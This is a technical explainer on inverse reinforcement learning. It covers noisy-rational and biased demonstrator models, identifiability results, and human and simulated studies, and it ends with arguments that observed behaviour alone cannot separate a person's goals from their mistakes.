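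The action-level model can make a worse path the most likely one. With β = 1, if each low path is worth 0.2 and the high road is worth 0, she takes the high road 45% of the time and each low path 27%. The path-level model always gives a better path a higher probability.

People may not behave as the path-level model predicts. If the two low paths differ by a single block, a driver may think of them as one route, and a 50–25–25 split would be more natural. The economist Gérard Debreu raised a similar objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. Adding a near-copy of one option should mostly take choices away from that option, but under the axiom it takes them from all the options in proportion.

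The path-level model also has a weakness when outcomes are uncertain. Ziebart and colleagues' approximation multiplies the weight of a path by the chance of its random events, which gives extra weight to lucky paths, as though the demonstrator could choose her luck. They assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Ziebart corrected this in 2010 with a version in which she chooses each action before its outcome is known. In that version, the value of a state is

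V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s, a)),

and the Q-values use V for the states that follow. The value therefore takes her future noise into account, and a place with several good continuations counts for a little more than a place with one. At the junction, this makes the low road twice as likely as the high one, which again gives each path a third.

### What the errors reveal

A demonstrator who never erred would always go left under goal A. The observer would learn that left is best, but not whether the middle route is almost as good or terrible. Errors provide this information because, under the Boltzmann rule, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals β times the difference in their Q-values. The man goes left 20 times as often as right, and log 20 is about 3, the difference in worth between the two routes. Later work found that some systematic kinds of irrationality reveal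 even more.

This is limited in practice because serious errors are rare. In 100 walks he would take the right-hand route only three or four times, which gives a rough estimate of how much worse it is. If that route were worse by 10, he would take it about once in 30,000 walks, and the observer would learn only that it is bad.

The observer also cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, since only their product appears in the rule. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 with β = 1 give the same probabilities as rewards of 30, 20 and 0 with β = 0.1. His choices could therefore come from weak preferences followed carefully or strong ones followed carelessly. The best route is the same in both cases, but the difference matters if the system has to weigh his walk against something else, such as another person's time.

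When the scale of the rewards is fixed in advance, the assumed β determines how strongly his actions affect the system's estimate of his goal. Suppose the system keeps the rewards in the table but assumes β = 0.1. After he chooses left, left and middle, the probability of goal A is only 0.65. Going left is then worth 1.94 on average, so the system takes the middle route, which is worth 2 under either goal.

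Using a single β for all situations is a simplification. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a β that varies with the state, since a person may be skilled at some parts of a task and clumsy at others. Letting β vary makes the ambiguity worse. Lerner notes that data from only one person cannot show which set of parameters describes the reward and which describes the errors. The proposal relies on data from several people who share a goal, and its planned experiments on human data have not yet been done.

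### Present and future rewards

For sequences of choices, noise removes some of the ambiguity described earlier but leaves an important part. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the observer knows the policy π exactly, as well as β, γ and the transition probabilities. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward function makes π the demonstrator's policy and v her values:

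R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state).

With a noisily rational demonstrator, the reward of each rejected action has an exact value once v is fixed, whereas with an optimal demonstrator it could be anything low enough. But v is completely free, because each choice reflects the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what comes next, and the observer can't separate the two. On the street with three places and two actions, there are six unknown rewards, and the demonstrator's choice frequencies give three constraints on them.

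One solution is to set v to zero everywhere, so that (with β = 1) the reward of each action is the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. This reward function describes someone who likes doing what she usually does and has no further aim. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that it still ranks policies correctly, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. A system can therefore find the best policy in the original environment without knowing the true reward function, if the demonstrator follows the assumed rule.

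At the junction, planning with log-probability rewards can beat copying the most frequent action. Suppose the high road is worth 0.2 and the low paths are worth 0. A path-level demonstrator with β = 1 takes the low road 62% of the time because it leads to two paths, so a machine that copied her usual turn would also take it. The log-probability reward is −0.97 for the high road. For each low path, it is −0.48 for the first turn plus −0.69 for the second, or −1.17 in total. A planner that adds up the rewards therefore takes the high road, by a margin of exactly 0.2.

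### Watching in more than one environment

The choice of v matters in a new environment. One way to determine v is to watch the same person in different conditions, as with the barrier on the street.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an observer could learn about a demonstrator's rewards by designing the environments it acts in. Their demonstrator is optimal and has a reward for each state. They showed that the observer can determine these rewards except for their scale and a constant added to all of them, as long as the demonstrator isn't indifferent to all states.

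The observer first pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator choose between the two in each pair. The observer then pairs up the winners, repeating this until only the best state is left, and finds the worst state in a similar way. For every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there permanently and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the woman on the street is indifferent between the square and a gamble with a 70% chance of the library and a 30% chance of the station, the square is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each answer halves the range of possible values, and the observer can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the allowed error.

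Nobody can rearrange a real city like this. Amin and Singh also considered an observer who could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best of the 1,300 combinations of maze and settings they tried had an error of more than 5 for at least one square.

Cao and colleagues proved a related result for noisy demonstrators. Two environments are usually enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, if they differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors. The proof takes β as known, which fixes the scale of the rewards, and assumes the person has the same reward function in both environments. If the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated choice frequencies become large errors in the rewards.

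Demonstrations take people's time, so it helps to choose environments well. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward function. It then repeatedly asks for a demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward function still uncertain. The loss from acting on the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however many environments there are to choose from. They report that the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to infer an equally transferable reward. They assume that β is known and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the assumed β is wrong, the guarantee gains an error term that further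 demonstrations do not remove.

### Errors or unseen reasons

The claim that a system can improve on a Boltzmann-rational person depends on treating the noise as error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume instead that the person sees things the observer does not, so a choice that looks random may have a good reason behind it.

Suppose that every morning each route has a bonus or penalty that only the man can see, such as rain on the riverbank or a friend at the market. If these follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, a man who always picks the best route that morning will follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. With bonuses that average zero and a spread that corresponds to β = 1, his walks under goal A are worth log(e³ + e² + e⁰) = 3.35 on average. A system that always goes left gets 3, so it now does 0.35 worse than the man instead of 0.36 better, although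 his choice probabilities are the same in both cases.

The demonstrator's choices alone therefore cannot show which interpretation is right. A designer needs other evidence, such as whether the demonstrator later regrets taking the middle route, or whether his choices look less random once the system also has weather data.

### Tests on people

Cognitive scientists use the same mathematics, under the name inverse planning, to study how people understand each other. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, reported three experiments in which participants watched an animated figure move through simple mazes and judged where it was heading. Their judgements closely matched the probabilities from a Bayesian model in which the figure planned its path to a goal with some noise, although for some animations the match required a model in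 which the figure could change its goal partway.

These experiments tested observers, and they are evidence that people interpret behaviour much as Bayesian IRL does. They don't show whether people also behave as the model assumes.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS data they collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They represented the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states, and described each path by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. After discarding about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted the models to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model predicted the route of a trip from its start and end.

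| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann over actions, most likely path | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann over actions, lowest-cost path | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The inferred preferences predicted routes better than travel time alone. The choice between actions and whole paths made a smaller difference, about one percentage point in shared distance, but Ziebart and colleagues report that it was statistically significant.

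Even the best model missed more than a tenth of the route on nearly half the trips. Drivers may have made some of these departures by mistake, but they probably had reasons for others that the features did not include, such as the time of day or the weather. Ziebart and colleagues mention drivers who avoid a road only at rush hour, or a steep one in winter.

The test also scores the model on its agreement with the drivers, so choosing a route that a driver would have preferred on reflection would have lowered its score. The results therefore support the noisy model as a description of how drivers choose, but they don't show that the system can choose better than the drivers.

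*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a network with hundreds of millions of states. Calculating a noisy traveller's choices across such a network takes much more computation than finding a single best route. The method calculates noisy choices up to a chosen planning horizon, then switches to finding the best route. Google's own account of the work gives the reported improvement in route quality as a relative gain in match rate, the share of trips on which the suggested route is exactly the one people took. This measure, too, counts a suggestion as a miss when it is better than the traveller's own choice.

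## Demonstrators with false beliefs and systematic biases, from 2015

The Boltzmann rule lets a system infer a person's preferences despite random errors. But many human errors are systematic, because people hold false beliefs, give in to temptation or don't plan far enough ahead. A model that treats all errors as random noise tends to misinterpret systematic ones as preferences, since it takes whatever a person does most often to be what she wants most. Researchers have therefore included specific systematic errors in the demonstrator model. By 2014, some had studied how to infer the preferences of people with false beliefs, and a model from 2015 combined false beliefs with a bias towards immediate rewards.

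### A walker who has the routes swapped

Suppose the man with three routes to work has goal B, so he likes the market, but he wrongly believes that the market is on the left and the river on the right. A real commuter would soon notice the mistake, but assume that he doesn't. He now goes left 70.5% of the time, takes the middle route 25.9% of the time and goes right 3.5% of the time. A man with goal A who knew the streets would do the same. Under goal B, the first man's walks are worth 0.705 × 0 + 0.259 × 2 + 0.035 × 3 on average, or 0.62.

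A system observes him go left, left and middle. If its demonstrator model allows only for noise, it again assigns goal A a probability of 0.998. It then goes left every day and earns 0. The man does better because his random errors take him to a better route some mornings.

Now suppose the system gives even odds to the possibility that he has the routes swapped. There are four explanations to compare:

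| Goal | His belief | Probability of the three walks | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.129 | 49.9% |
| A | Swapped | 0.0003 | 0.1% |
| B | Correct | 0.0003 | 0.1% |
| B | Swapped | 0.129 | 49.9% |

The two goals are still equally likely, so left and right are each worth 1.5 on average. The system takes the middle route and earns 2. More walks would not help, because the two leading explanations predict the same choices. The outcome depends on the prior. If the system had initially put the chance that he had the routes swapped below about one in three, it would have gone left and earned 0.

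With evidence about his belief, the system could identify his goal. If he told a friend to take the left route to see the market, the system could infer that he had goal B, then go right and earn 3.

### Temptation at the donut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016; first posted online in December 2015) presents a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. The paper's example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

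They studied a bias called hyperbolic discounting. With the discount factor γ used so far, waiting one more day always shrinks a reward's value by the same proportion. A hyperbolic discounter instead divides the value of a reward that is d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the discounting. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to the discounter today, so she would rather have $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

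Her behaviour also depends on whether she expects this. Evans and colleagues distinguish a Naive agent, who assumes her future self will share her present valuations, from a Sophisticated agent, who predicts her own changes of mind. They illustrate the difference with Alice and Beth, who both prefer a vegetarian café to donuts. The shortest route to the café passes a donut shop, and another branch of the same shop is slightly closer to where they start.

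Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose lunch at the café is worth 10 and donuts are worth 6, with k = 1 per minute. The café is 10 minutes away, the donut shop on the way is 8 minutes away, and the other branch is 7 minutes away. At the start, lunch is worth 10/11 = 0.91 and the nearest donuts are worth 6/8 = 0.75, so Alice, who is Naive, sets out for the café. Two minutes before she reaches the donut shop, lunch and donuts are each worth 2 to her (10/5 and 6/3). After that the donuts are worth more, and she goes in. Beth, who is Sophisticated, knows that she would do the same, so she takes an 11-minute route that avoids both donut shops, which makes lunch worth 10/12 = 0.83 to her.

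In the formal model, an agent planning for a moment d steps ahead chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β × EU(s, a, d)), where

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1).

U is the reward function, s′ is the next state and a′ is what the agent expects to do there. The Naive agent predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, while the Sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0 because there will be no delay once she is there. Both use a delay of 0 when they choose. In a further version, the agent is uncertain about things such as whether a shop is open, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

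The observer considers many combinations of reward function, beliefs, agent type, k and β, and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each given the observed path. Evans and colleagues wrote the agent as a short program and used software that does this inference automatically. A researcher can study a different bias by changing the agent's program.

Alice's path is hard to explain without a bias. If she had wanted donuts, she would have gone to the closer branch, so the model infers that she is either very noisy or Naive. If she is Naive and there is no noise, the numbers above imply that lunch at the café is worth more than 8.25 to her, because she set out for it, and less than 18, because she gave in at the donut shop's door. Beth's detour has more possible explanations. For example, if it passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

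In one example, an agent eats donuts twice and goes to the café once, by Beth's roundabout route. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, while a model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts. The 0.59 favors the café only slightly, and it rises if the prior treats very noisy agents as less likely.

Evans and colleagues then compared the model with human judges:

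- In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two paths after seeing the agent choose the café twice before. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's path and avoiding temptation for Beth's.
- In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier choices or knowing whether the agent had accurate beliefs. False beliefs and simple preferences now scored higher than temptation, and the model ranked the same three explanations at the top.
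- In the third, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% inferred that the agent preferred the café.

The last result is weak because its margin of error was 7 percentage points, which makes it compatible with an even split. All three experiments also tested how people interpret an imaginary character's movements, so they cannot show whether the model would recover a real person's preferences. Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

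### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

Evans and colleagues estimated goals, beliefs and biases together, in very small problems. Many later methods assume that some of these are known and estimate the rest. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) describe this approach in general terms. Their planner has parameters for the reward function, the discount factor, beliefs about the environment and limits on reasoning. The researcher fixes some and infers the others from behaviour. Jarrett and colleagues consider some assumptions unavoidable, but argue that these can be much weaker than perfect rationality.

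*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who misunderstand how their actions affect the world, such as a driver who skids because she expects an icy road to behave like a dry one. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, but she calculates her Q-values using the transition probabilities T she believes in. Ordinary IRL assumes T is correct and solves for the reward function R. Reddy and colleagues first give the person tasks with known goals, so R is known, and solve for T. They can then use the inferred T to work out what she wants in a new task.

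This is one way to get the evidence missing from the route example. If someone asks the man to buy fruit at the market and he goes left, the observer learns that he has the routes swapped.

A single task is not enough in general. If the person always has the same destination, a model could explain all her actions by assuming she thinks each one leads straight there. Tasks with different goals rule this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the possible beliefs, so that the person may confuse one action with another, such as left with right, but can't expect an outcome that no available action would produce.

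In grid-world tests with simulated demonstrators, a standard maximum entropy method learned incorrect rewards when it assumed that the demonstrators understood the environment, and accurate rewards when it used their inferred beliefs.

They also ran a study in which 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The system then used these beliefs to help the players. It worked out where a player expected an action to take the craft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. This did not require a reward function, so the human study is evidence that the method can infer beliefs, but not that it can infer goals.

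The method needs tasks with known goals and a person whose beliefs stay the same. Reddy and colleagues say that it could in principle work without known goals, but that learning the right beliefs is then usually too difficult.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers a different kind of evidence, a person's choices between two short clips of behaviour. In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. In one clip the robot moves one step left, to the edge of a grid, and in the other it moves two steps towards the treasure. If the person thinks that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left re-enters on the right, she will prefer the first clip. A system that assumes she understands the grid will then infer that she values something at the left edge.

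Marklund and Van Roy instead assume that she scores each clip as

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s_T),

where r is her reward function and V(s_T) is her own estimate of what will happen after the clip ends. A false belief about the grid then changes V but not r. When two clips end in the same state, V is the same for both, and her choice depends only on r. The man on his way to work could compare recordings of two complete walks that end at his office. He would choose the one through the market, whichever side he thought it was on.

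They proved that if a person's choices between clips fit this formula, then r also ranks complete futures as she does. The proof assumes that some reward function represents her preferences, that she judges all clips using the same beliefs about how the future unfolds, and that under those beliefs the starting point stops mattering in the long run. In simulations, they recovered the reward function from choices based on false beliefs.

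### Limited computation

A person may know the rules perfectly and still miss the best action because finding it takes too much thought. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an action depends only on its value, so the rule predicts the same error rate for easy and hard problems with the same payoffs.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when the path there is easy to find. When the path to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, it goes to the blue star. No reward function makes both choices optimal, but an agent that can only look a few steps ahead would make both.

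Their model gives each agent a computational budget, such as the number of steps it searches ahead. The observer infers this budget along with the reward function. For each possible budget, the model calculates how likely an agent with that budget is to take the observed action, then averages these probabilities over the budgets. Many planning methods improve their answer step by step, so a single search 20 steps deep also produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps. This avoids a separate calculation for every budget, which would be slow.

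Jacob and colleagues first tested the budget model on simulated agents in a maze with five exits. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of their next moves correctly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps. It also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's inferred β barely differed between agents with different budgets. The test favoured the budget model because the agents followed it exactly.

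They then used human data. One dataset contained 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch was a more obvious purple. The budget was the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player would interpret a word. Another dataset contained human chess games. For these, the budget was the running time of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and chooses better moves the longer it runs.

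In these tests the model did at least as well as Boltzmann models, and the inferred budgets correlated with players' skill and task difficulty. The chess test measured how well the model predicted moves by players who all wanted to win. It supports the model of how people think, but gives little evidence of whether the model can infer an unknown goal.

### Limited attention

Before they plan, people also simplify the problem by ignoring most of what is around them. A driver overtaking another car needs to notice traffic in the next lane, but probably not a car parked across the road. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who chooses which objects to pay attention to and then drives as though nothing else existed.

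The driver tends to pay attention to sets of objects that lead to good driving, but each object in the set subtracts one point for effort. Each type of object also has a bias λ that makes the driver more or less likely to notice it. If λ for ice is −10, the driver will usually notice a patch of ice only if noticing it improves the expected outcome by more than 11 points. In the paper's example, this driver goes over one patch of ice but avoids a second, more dangerous one, while a driver with a bias of −100 goes over both.

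Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the reward function was known and tried to infer the biases. In a simple driving game with 1,000 simulated drivers, they could estimate biases about ice and traffic cones well, but not biases about parked cars, because a bias is harder to detect when acting on it does more harm. A driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and forfeits another 100 for reaching the goal. Drivers therefore tend to notice parked cars whatever their bias, so their driving reveals little about it.

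They also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain the same behaviour with an unusual reward. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, and let the IRL model include a bonus for driving on ice, random errors and a different discount factor. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, whereas the best IRL model mainly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. No ice bonus within the range they allowed could reproduce the driver's behaviour.

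In a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues placed simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, where the surrounding cars followed the paths of real traffic. The method recovered the biases of 215 such drivers from 80 short drives each, about 12 minutes in total. They did not test human drivers or infer rewards and biases together, and left both to future work.

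### Foresight that changes with the situation

How far ahead a person looks may change from one moment to the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds this into adversarial IRL, the method Fu and colleagues used in the experiment with the disabled "ant". In that method, one network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the machine's, which yields a reward function. The machine then learns to earn that reward.

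Kim and colleagues train several policies on one shared reward function. Each policy adds up the rewards over a different number of steps and uses a rough learned estimate of the rewards after that. Another network estimates from the current situation how likely the person is to be using each policy.

The human data came from two simulated road tasks, crossing a road on foot (52 people) and overtaking cars on a highway (47 people). The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the person's action in episodes held out from training.

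| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth of foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Most of the gain over standard adversarial IRL came from limiting foresight in the crossing task and from letting foresight vary in the overtaking task. Behavioural cloning still predicted individual actions best, as expected, since that is all it is trained to do. But when the models played the tasks themselves, the variable-foresight model's success rates were slightly closer to people's.

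The more realistic planner predicted people's behavior better but had little effect on the inferred goals. Its rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 with those of standard adversarial IRL in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task. Two training runs of the same method agreed only slightly better, with correlations between about 0.80 and 0.88. The study had no independent measure of people's goals, so it could not show which method inferred them more accurately.

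Kim and colleagues also looked for links with personality. People whose inferred foresight varied more in the crossing task reported less anxiety, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant after accounting for their task scores.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

All the models so far assume that a person's errors stay the same. But someone new to a task gets better at it, and her early choices may be a poor guide to what she wants. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers.

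As described earlier, they found that a machine can do about as well as a learner whose average regret shrinks to zero, but may never find out her reward function. This is because, if she takes the same action every time, the machine can't tell whether she has found the best action or is indifferent between all of them.

They proved a more positive result for a learner who keeps making Boltzmann errors. At each step, she chooses actions using her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values over time. The observer counts how often she takes each action and, as with any Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, infers the differences in reward from the logarithms of these frequencies. If her total error grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

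Suppose the man with the swapped routes discovers his mistake after ten walks. The right-hand route is really worth 3 more to him than the left. After 100 walks, the expected frequencies are 63.8% for right and 10.2% for left, which gives an estimated difference of log(63.8/10.2) = 1.8. After 1,000 walks, the estimate is 2.8. The early walks stay in the record, but their effect on the estimate shrinks as he takes more walks.

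The result is theoretical and was not tested on human or simulated data. It assumes that β is known, and the guarantee is weak if the person takes some actions very rarely. It also covers only errors that experience corrects, and someone who goes into the donut shop every day because of hyperbolic discounting may never stop.

### Records that omit what the demonstrator saw

Sometimes the demonstrator makes no mistake, but the observer lacks information. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. A system that acted on this inference would give B to everyone,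 including the patients who need A.

Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors chose well and ask how much missing information would be needed to explain their choices. They fit an ordinary IRL model to the records, then hold its reward function fixed and add a separate adjustment for each patient, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small. The average size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing but does not show what that information was.

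In simulated navigation tasks, the measure was 1.2 when one hidden left-or-right instruction guided the demonstrator, 1.1 when a single instruction governed two turns, and 2.7 when each turn had its own instruction. In a cancer treatment simulator, it rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition from the model.

They also applied the method to real records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, whose doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. With all the recorded variables, ordinary IRL matched 63% of the doctors' decisions. The adjustments raised this to 89% and had an average size of 5.63. When the model had only the time as input, the average size rose to 13.66. Adding variables that barely helped predict treatment left it almost unchanged, at 13.56. The measure therefore seems to respond to information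 that matters for the decision rather than to the number of variables.

The improvement from 63% to 89% is not evidence that the doctors were right. Each patient has their own adjustment, and Benac and colleagues point out that a large enough adjustment could reproduce any sequence of treatments. The adjustments would explain a doctor's mistakes as readily as they would explain good decisions based on information missing from the records. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors more.

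## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes, 2015 to 2018

For both the doctors' records and the man with the swapped routes, two accounts of the person fit the behaviour equally well, and what is a goal in one account is a mistake in the other. More data of the same kind would not have shown which account was right. Between 2015 and 2018, a few researchers concluded that no amount of behaviour could show this without further assumptions.

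### What a perfect model of a person leaves out

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the argument informally in a 2015 essay, which the AI Alignment Forum reposted in 2018. He considered a system that observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences and tries to satisfy them. He thought this approach particularly promising, partly because researchers could start building such systems immediately. But it depends on treating the user as an imperfect rational agent and working out what values the user is pursuing.

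Christiano points out that a more accurate model of a person is not necessarily a better one, unlike in most of machine learning, because even a perfectly accurate model supports only imitation. A system that chose each route as often as the man with three routes to work would do exactly as well as he does. To do better, it has to add the claim that some of his walks are mistakes. We cannot test this claim by observing his walks, since he may have had private reasons for them.

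Any gain over the demonstrator therefore comes from the account of mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". This account determines which parts of the person's behaviour the system should keep and which to discard. He notes that existing accounts were very simple, mostly random noise with a bias towards better actions, whereas real decisions come from many interacting processes. He doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely. Ordinary training would not produce such a description either, because two models that predict the same actions get the same score even if they label different actions as mistakes.

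A good fit to a person's behaviour is little evidence that the model has found their actual reward function. If the reward can be any function of states and actions, the maximum entropy model fits a biased person as well as a noisily rational one. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, the reward function the model returns for the biased person need not be that person's own.

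Christiano defined the "easy goal inference problem" to separate this problem from a shortage of data or computing power. The system has unlimited computation and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He considered even this version wide open, and still very hard when the person makes simple decisions in a toy world. He expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well and match experts, so he wanted to know what would still be missing once they existed.

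Christiano concedes that in a narrow enough domain, people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, where decisions have consequences far outside any simple domain. The earlier experiments with taxi drivers, a helicopter pilot and map users were all in narrow domains.

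### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) formalised the problem in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. They presented a revised version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, at a machine-learning conference later that year.

They assume, as Christiano does, that the observer already knows everything the person would do. The observer also knows the environment. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). The pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. To keep the notation simple, they assume a deterministic policy and rewards between −1 and 1.

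The central theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π for any R.

Observing the person therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out very few planners, because a planner remains possible as long as at least one reward function would make it produce the observed policy π.

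The planner in the proof is an implausible model of a person, because it describes someone whose goals have no influence on what she does, but the theorem doesn't require it to be realistic. The theorem shows that the requirement to fit the behaviour does not by itself narrow down the person's goals, so excluding this planner requires something else. More realistic planners also cause problems, such as the one that describes a man who mixes up the locations of the market and the river.

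The second theorem gives a lower bound on the worst-case regret of a system that acts despite this ignorance. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is V*(R) − V(π, R), where V(π, R) is the value of π under R and V*(R) is the value of the best policy under R. Whatever policy the system chooses, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

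To see why, compare a reward function R with its negative, −R, which turns every reward into an equal penalty. Changing the sign of every reward changes the sign of a policy's value, so V(π, −R) = −V(π, R). When the regrets of π under R and −R are added together, these two terms cancel:

Regret under R + regret under −R = V*(R) + V*(−R).

The best policy for −R is the worst policy for R, so the right-hand side is the gap between the best and worst policies under R. For the R with the widest gap, this gap equals the largest possible regret. The two regrets add up to the gap, so at least one of them must be half of it or more. By the first theorem, both R and −R are compatible with everything the person does, so the observer cannot rule out the worse case. The bound comes from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about systems that receive a corrupted reward signal.

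Suppose a man has only two routes to work, each worth anything from −1 to 1 to him. A system that always chooses left for him could have a regret of 2, if left is worth −1 and right is worth 1. If it tosses a coin each morning instead, its expected regret is at most 1. No policy can guarantee less, and tossing a coin doesn't require observing the man's behaviour.

This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't predict that a real system would do badly. It also assumes that the observer has no view about which planners are plausible. Such "no free lunch" theorems are common in machine learning, and they usually no longer apply once the learner prefers simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong make the more surprising claim that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem here.

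### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simpler explanation when several fit the facts. Its most general mathematical form uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. An observer could use this measure to compare pairs of planners and reward functions, and prefer the pair with the shortest program.

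Suppose the man goes left on dry days and takes the middle route on wet days. Three very simple pairs produce this behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function | What a system with that reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Copy him |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Avoid whatever he does |
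| Indifferent: follows his policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |

None of these is useful to a system meant to help him. Under the rational pair, the man's only aim is to do what he already does, so the system can only imitate him, as Christiano said. This pair resembles the log-probability reward from earlier, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator.

The three pairs are simple because each is just the policy plus a few lines of code. No compatible pair can be much simpler, because applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy. In an invented example, the shortest program for the man's policy has 1,000 bits and each extra instruction takes 20. A pair must then have at least 980 bits, because adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward function" to a shorter pair would give a program for the policy with fewer than 1,000 bits. If each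 of the three pairs needs one extra instruction, none is longer than 1,020 bits, so all three are within 40 bits of the minimum.

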